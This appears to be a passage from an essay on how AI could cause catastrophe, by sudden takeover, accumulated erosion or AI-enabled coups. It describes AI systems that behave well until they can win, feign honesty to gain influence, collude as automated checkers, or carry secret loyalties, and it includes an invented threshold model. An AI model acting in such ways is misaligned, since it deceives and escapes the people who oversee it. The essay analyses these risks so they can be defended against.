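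This reason to wait could be strong. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has a 20% chance of winning if it attacks now and a 99% chance in two years, but there is a 30% chance that its developers will replace it or discover its plans in the meantime. If it waits, its chance of winning is 0.70 × 0.99, or about 69%. Waiting remains the better choice unless the developers have more than about an 80% chance of stopping it first.

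AI companies replace their models often, so an early model might well face odds that bad. It would then do better to attack too soon than to wait, and the attack would warn people. An AI that expected its successors to share its goals would have less reason to hurry.

Lawfare's review of the book finds that it leaves three questions open: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. The second question matters most for the comparison with slow decline. It is much harder to show that an AI will ever be powerful enough to defeat everyone else than to explain why such an AI would wait for the right moment. MIRI points out that the program AlphaGo Zero took three days to go from knowing nothing about the board game Go to surpassing every human player. But Go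 has fixed rules, and a program can practise by playing millions of games against itself, whereas an AI couldn't practise overthrowing governments that way.

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. This figure is their judgement, not a calculation, and it depends on answers to all three of Lawfare's questions.

### Disempowerment spirals

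Both hypotheses need an explanation of why people wouldn't notice the danger and stop it. *Disempowerment spirals*, an essay on how complex systems fail, offers a possible explanation. In a disempowerment spiral, a threat weakens its victims' ability to respond to it, so the threat grows and weakens them further.

The essay's main example is a city that organised crime is slowly taking over. The gang intimidates witnesses, bribes officers and builds a reputation that keeps everyone else quiet, so it doesn't have to defeat the police in battle. Each success makes the next one easier, until the city can no longer free itself without outside help.

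*Disempowerment spirals* divides the capacity to respond into three parts:

| Capacity | What it involves | How a threat can damage it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Noticing the problem and working out what to do | A hostile group infiltrates an intelligence service and tampers with its information |
| Coordination | Getting people to act together | Political polarisation destroys trust |
| Implementation | Carrying out the plan | Bombardment destroys the factories that make computer chips |

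One event, such as a failure of the telephone and internet networks, can damage reasoning, coordination and implementation. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, fake news damages reasoning, distrust damages coordination and a blackout damages implementation. This explains why problems that governments could have handled one at a time are so dangerous together.

The damage usually extends beyond the original threat. HIV weakens the immune system, and the patient may then die of an infection that a healthy person would barely notice. A society that can no longer agree on anything is similarly exposed to dangers unrelated to the original quarrel. *Disempowerment spirals* therefore recommends asking what could leave people unable to respond to threats in general, as well as which particular threats they face.

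The essay suggests that most existential risks, including most of those from AI, involve a spiral of this kind. Its argument is that people now have considerable power over their surroundings, so if things go very badly wrong, they must have lost some of that power along the way. The essay acknowledges that this argument isn't tight and includes the best counterargument, which is that people may never have been capable enough to see the largest dangers coming or to agree on an answer. A superintelligence that arrived suddenly could be such a danger, since it could defeat people even if they hadn't grown weaker.

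### A simple model of the critical threshold

In a spiral, people can lose the ability to contain a threat long before they are defeated. The following model is an original illustration of how this can happen, and its numbers are invented. It follows two quantities over time:

dT/dt = T(g − rC)

dC/dt = −hT

*T* is the size of the threat and *C* is the society's capacity to respond, with 1 meaning full strength. The left-hand sides are the rates at which *T* and *C* change. The threat would grow at rate *g* if nobody opposed it, *r* measures how effectively capacity counters the threat, and *h* measures how quickly the threat destroys capacity. *T*₀ and *C*₀ are the starting values.

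Let *g* be 0.1, *r* be 0.3 and *h* be 0.2. With capacity at full strength, the threat shrinks at a rate of 20% per unit of time, because 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2. But the threat damages capacity as long as it lasts, and if capacity falls below *g*/*r*, about 0.33, the threat starts to grow. The outcome depends on whether the threat dies away before capacity falls that far.

Dividing the first equation by the second shows how much the threat changes as capacity changes:

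dT/dC = (rC − g)/h

Adding up these changes from *C*₀ down to *g*/*r* gives the largest threat that the society can contain. If *rC*₀ is greater than *g*, it succeeds only when

T₀ < (rC₀ − g)² / (2rh)

With the numbers above, the largest threat that a society at full strength can survive is 0.33. If capacity starts at 0.8, the limit is 0.16, so losing a fifth of its capacity roughly halves the threat the society can survive.

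A threat above the limit can look beaten at first. If a threat of size 0.4 strikes a society that is at full strength, the threat shrinks to 0.07 as the society's capacity falls to 0.33, and then it grows again. Officials who measured only the threat would see it fall by about five-sixths and might well declare victory. They would also have to measure the society's capacity to know that they were losing.

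In the model, small harms can also accumulate. Suppose four threats of size 0.1 arrive, each after the last has died away, and nobody repairs the damage in between.

| Threat | Largest threat the society could contain | Result | Capacity afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.33 | Contained | 0.89 |
| Second | 0.23 | Contained | 0.75 |
| Third | 0.13 | Contained | 0.54 |
| Fourth | 0.03 | Out of control | Keeps falling |

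The fourth threat is no larger than the first, but the society can no longer contain it. The first three threats remove 0.11, 0.14 and 0.21 of capacity, so growing damage from equal shocks would be a useful warning.

Suppose instead that the threat is hidden. It starts at 0.05, grows at rate *g* while nobody opposes it, and does no damage until people discover it. If people discover it after 10 units of time, it has reached 0.14, and even the society at 0.8 can contain it. After 15, it has reached 0.22, and only the society at full strength can. After 20, it has reached 0.37, and neither can. MIRI fears something close to this, but thinks a superintelligence would grow much faster than any society could respond.

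The model leaves out repair and the precautions people take after a crisis, which can make them stronger. If people restored their full capacity after each threat, all four threats in the table would fail. The model also combines three kinds of capacity in one number, although a society might reason well and still be unable to coordinate. It leaves out chance, and its threat doesn't choose when to attack. It would eventually push capacity below zero, which makes no sense, so it is useful only for finding the threshold. Nobody could fill in the numbers for AI either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly compares what AI can do with how well people can control it, and warns that neither has an agreed measure.

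### How slow damage can make a sudden takeover possible

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, linked the slow and fast routes to failure in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. He thought failure would probably not come from a powerful AI taking its creators by surprise, though he expected something closer to that if AI progressed very fast.

In the first half of Christiano's account, which he calls "going out with a whimper", AI makes organisations much better at reaching goals they can measure. A police force can measure complaints more easily than crime, so an AI used to reduce complaints may do so by hiding failures and discouraging people from complaining. Companies may increase their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. People get richer for a time, and experts disagree about whether anything is wrong. Some countries may try to slow down, but they fall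 behind the others.

In the second half, some AI systems come to seek influence. Developers train AI by keeping whatever scores well, and a system that seeks influence has a reason to score well because people will then give it more to do. Christiano didn't know how often training would produce such systems. Once it did, rewarding systems that seem honest could favour those best at seeming honest.

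He describes the safeguards against such systems as "immune systems", which work only while they are more sophisticated than what they are meant to detect. If AI becomes too sophisticated for people to check, the checking will have to be automated. The AI that does the checking might then seek influence itself, in which case it would let through the systems it was supposed to stop.

For years these systems mostly gain influence by being useful. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. Eventually people depend on AI so heavily that they couldn't recover if many systems failed together. Christiano expects such a collapse to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, because that is when recovery would first become impossible. A few systems fail, their failures disrupt others, and influence-seeking systems stop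 cooperating because they no longer gain from it.

Christiano's scenario resembles Kasirzadeh's, including the possible cyberattack, but it better explains why the damage would be permanent. Survivors might rebuild after the collapse she describes, whereas in his scenario they would face powerful AI systems that they couldn't get rid of. He adds that humans could also lose control without any visible destruction, if generals gave an order and found that automated forces ignored it.

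People could also use AI to seize power for themselves. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that this will become much easier once AI can replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help. They identify three sources of danger:

- Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- Developers could build AI systems with secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might order its AI workforce to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, and that generation could pass the loyalty on until it reached military robots.
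- A few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a coup, design weapons or hack into an army's automated forces.

A seizure of power could be quick. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening. But the safeguards against it could weaken much earlier. In one of Forethought's examples, an army rushes to buy robot soldiers because of tension with a rival. The robots must obey both the law and the head of state, and nobody decides which takes priority if they conflict. This might cause no harm for years, until a head of state gives an illegal order.

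Such a coup could lead to the takeover that MIRI fears. A commenter in an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that the coup's leader would have to trust AI to seize power for him and would have few people left to monitor it. If the AI had goals of its own, he would have removed most of the people who could stop it.

All of this requires AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, as Forethought acknowledges. But the coup scenarios need fewer assumptions than a takeover by AI alone, because their AI only has to follow orders, and many people throughout history have wanted to seize power.

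### Whether accumulated damage could be enough

Some critics of the accumulative hypothesis would say that erosion is only a risk factor. It makes a catastrophe more likely or more severe, but something else has to cause it. Ord uses "risk factor" this way, and his main example is a war between great powers, which could lead to an existential catastrophe without being one. Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario is open to this objection because the cyberattack and the wars cause so much of the harm.

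Erosion can be important even if the objection is right about the label. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a huge cyberattack in the next decade, and that a healthy society would fail to recover from 1% of such attacks and a weakened one from 20%. The chance of permanent collapse is then 0.1% for the healthy society and 2% for the weakened one, so erosion makes collapse twenty times as likely. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real effect. Policymakers need to know its size, because if the true ratio were close to one, money spent on preventing attacks would do more good than money spent on resilience.

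A second, more damaging objection is that civilisations have collapsed before, and people survived and built new ones. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more closely connected, and cites how Covid-19 spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. This shows that harm can spread quickly, but not that it would last, since most economies were growing again within about a year.

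In a footnote, *The AI Risk Spectrum* describes an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation as possible but extremely improbable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* explains why such claims need separate evidence for each step. Someone who predicts extinction has to show why people in very different places would all fail to survive and adapt, while a prediction of permanent collapse requires showing why the survivors could never build another viable civilisation, even one unlike the present one. Evidence that AI could black out a continent doesn't establish either claim.

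The accumulative hypothesis is therefore most convincing when something lasting prevents recovery. In Christiano's account, the AI systems themselves prevent it. After an AI-enabled coup, a ruler whose automated army never deserts could do the same. Otherwise, the evidence supports a weaker version that Kasirzadeh also allows, in which accumulated damage leads to a catastrophe that humanity survives.

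The hypothesis may also be too easy to confirm. After any disaster, a historian can find earlier weaknesses and say that they accumulated. Kasirzadeh's diagram of the process includes temporary recoveries, so a good year doesn't count against the hypothesis. She leaves the level of the critical threshold to later research and proposes computer simulations to study it.

Making predictions in advance would be better. If AI is eroding resilience, countries that rely on it heavily should take longer to recover from blackouts, market crashes and false rumours than they did from similar shocks ten years earlier, and longer than countries that rely on it less. Recovery times that stayed the same or shortened as AI spread would be good evidence against the hypothesis.

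The sudden-takeover argument has the same problem, perhaps in a worse form. If a dangerous AI would behave well until it could win, people would see good behaviour whether or not the AI was safe. The reading list in 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* includes a critique of the book by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu titled *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. MIRI could reply that its argument makes claims about how goals and training work, which researchers can test on weaker AI systems. This reply is reasonable, but such tests can't settle whether a much more capable AI would behave the same way.

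### Warning signs and where to spend effort

| | What might give a warning | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | Deception or attempts to escape by weaker AI systems, or possibly nothing | Limits on building superintelligence and a way to stop development quickly |
| Accumulated collapse | Slower recovery from similar shocks | Monitoring in many sectors, backup systems and prompt repair |
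| AI-enabled coup | Government or military AI that puts one person's orders above the law | Audits for secret loyalties and purchases from several suppliers |

People who work on AI policy often hope for a warning shot, an event that alerts the public to a larger danger, often by causing harm short of an existential catastrophe. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* points out that a warning shot succeeds only if society responds well. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it will in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a disaster people survived would almost certainly involve a much weaker AI, so people might learn the wrong lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, AI companies might argue that they had to hurry to build an AI that could defend against pandemics.

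Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that a warning is useful only to people who can work out what went wrong. NASA's engineers understood the Apollo 1 spacecraft well enough to trace the probable cause of the fire that killed its crew in 1967, and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the moon succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, its developers usually retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding the exact cause.

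Yudkowsky and Soares cite the FAA as another organisation that learns from its accidents. But the FAA let the 737 MAX keep flying after the Lion Air crash, although its own analysts had forecast more crashes. A government can understand a warning and still not act on it. Their best example of this is Covid-19. Whether or not the virus came from a laboratory, the pandemic gave governments a strong reason to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, but in August 2025 such research was continuing largely without restriction around the world. They conclude that people need to prepare a response before the warning comes.

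*Disempowerment spirals* gives similar advice for different reasons. If the critical threshold comes well before the final disaster, researchers should spend less time on how that disaster might unfold and more on finding small problems early, when they are easy to contain. The drawback, according to Christiano, is that people who fix every small failure may never have a medium-sized one that persuades them to pay for better safeguards. Publishing the small failures would reduce this problem, much as reports of near misses help airlines learn without a crash.

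The remedies for different routes can also conflict. Against sudden takeover, MIRI wants a global ban on superintelligence and an "off-switch" for AI development. Governments would track the specialised computer chips, allow advanced work only at a few monitored sites, and agree in advance who could order it to stop. Kasirzadeh likewise recommends central control of the most advanced AI, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation treaties. For accumulated damage, she prefers many separate bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, as financial regulators do.

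Forethought warns against centralising AI development unless other dangers make it necessary, because whoever ran the only advanced project would be in the best position to stage a coup. A body that could stop AI work but did none of its own would be safer than a single government project. It would still need outside supervision, since its officials could shut down their rivals' projects and spare one they favoured.

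How to divide funding depends mostly on whether people could ever resist a superintelligence. If MIRI is right that they couldn't, backup power stations and honest courts would be useless once one existed, and nearly all the effort should go into preventing anyone from building one. If a coup or a series of failures is more likely, then early detection, independent courts and working backups would help against both. These measures might also make prevention easier, because a ban on superintelligence would need inspectors who could recognise a violation and governments that could still agree to act on it.
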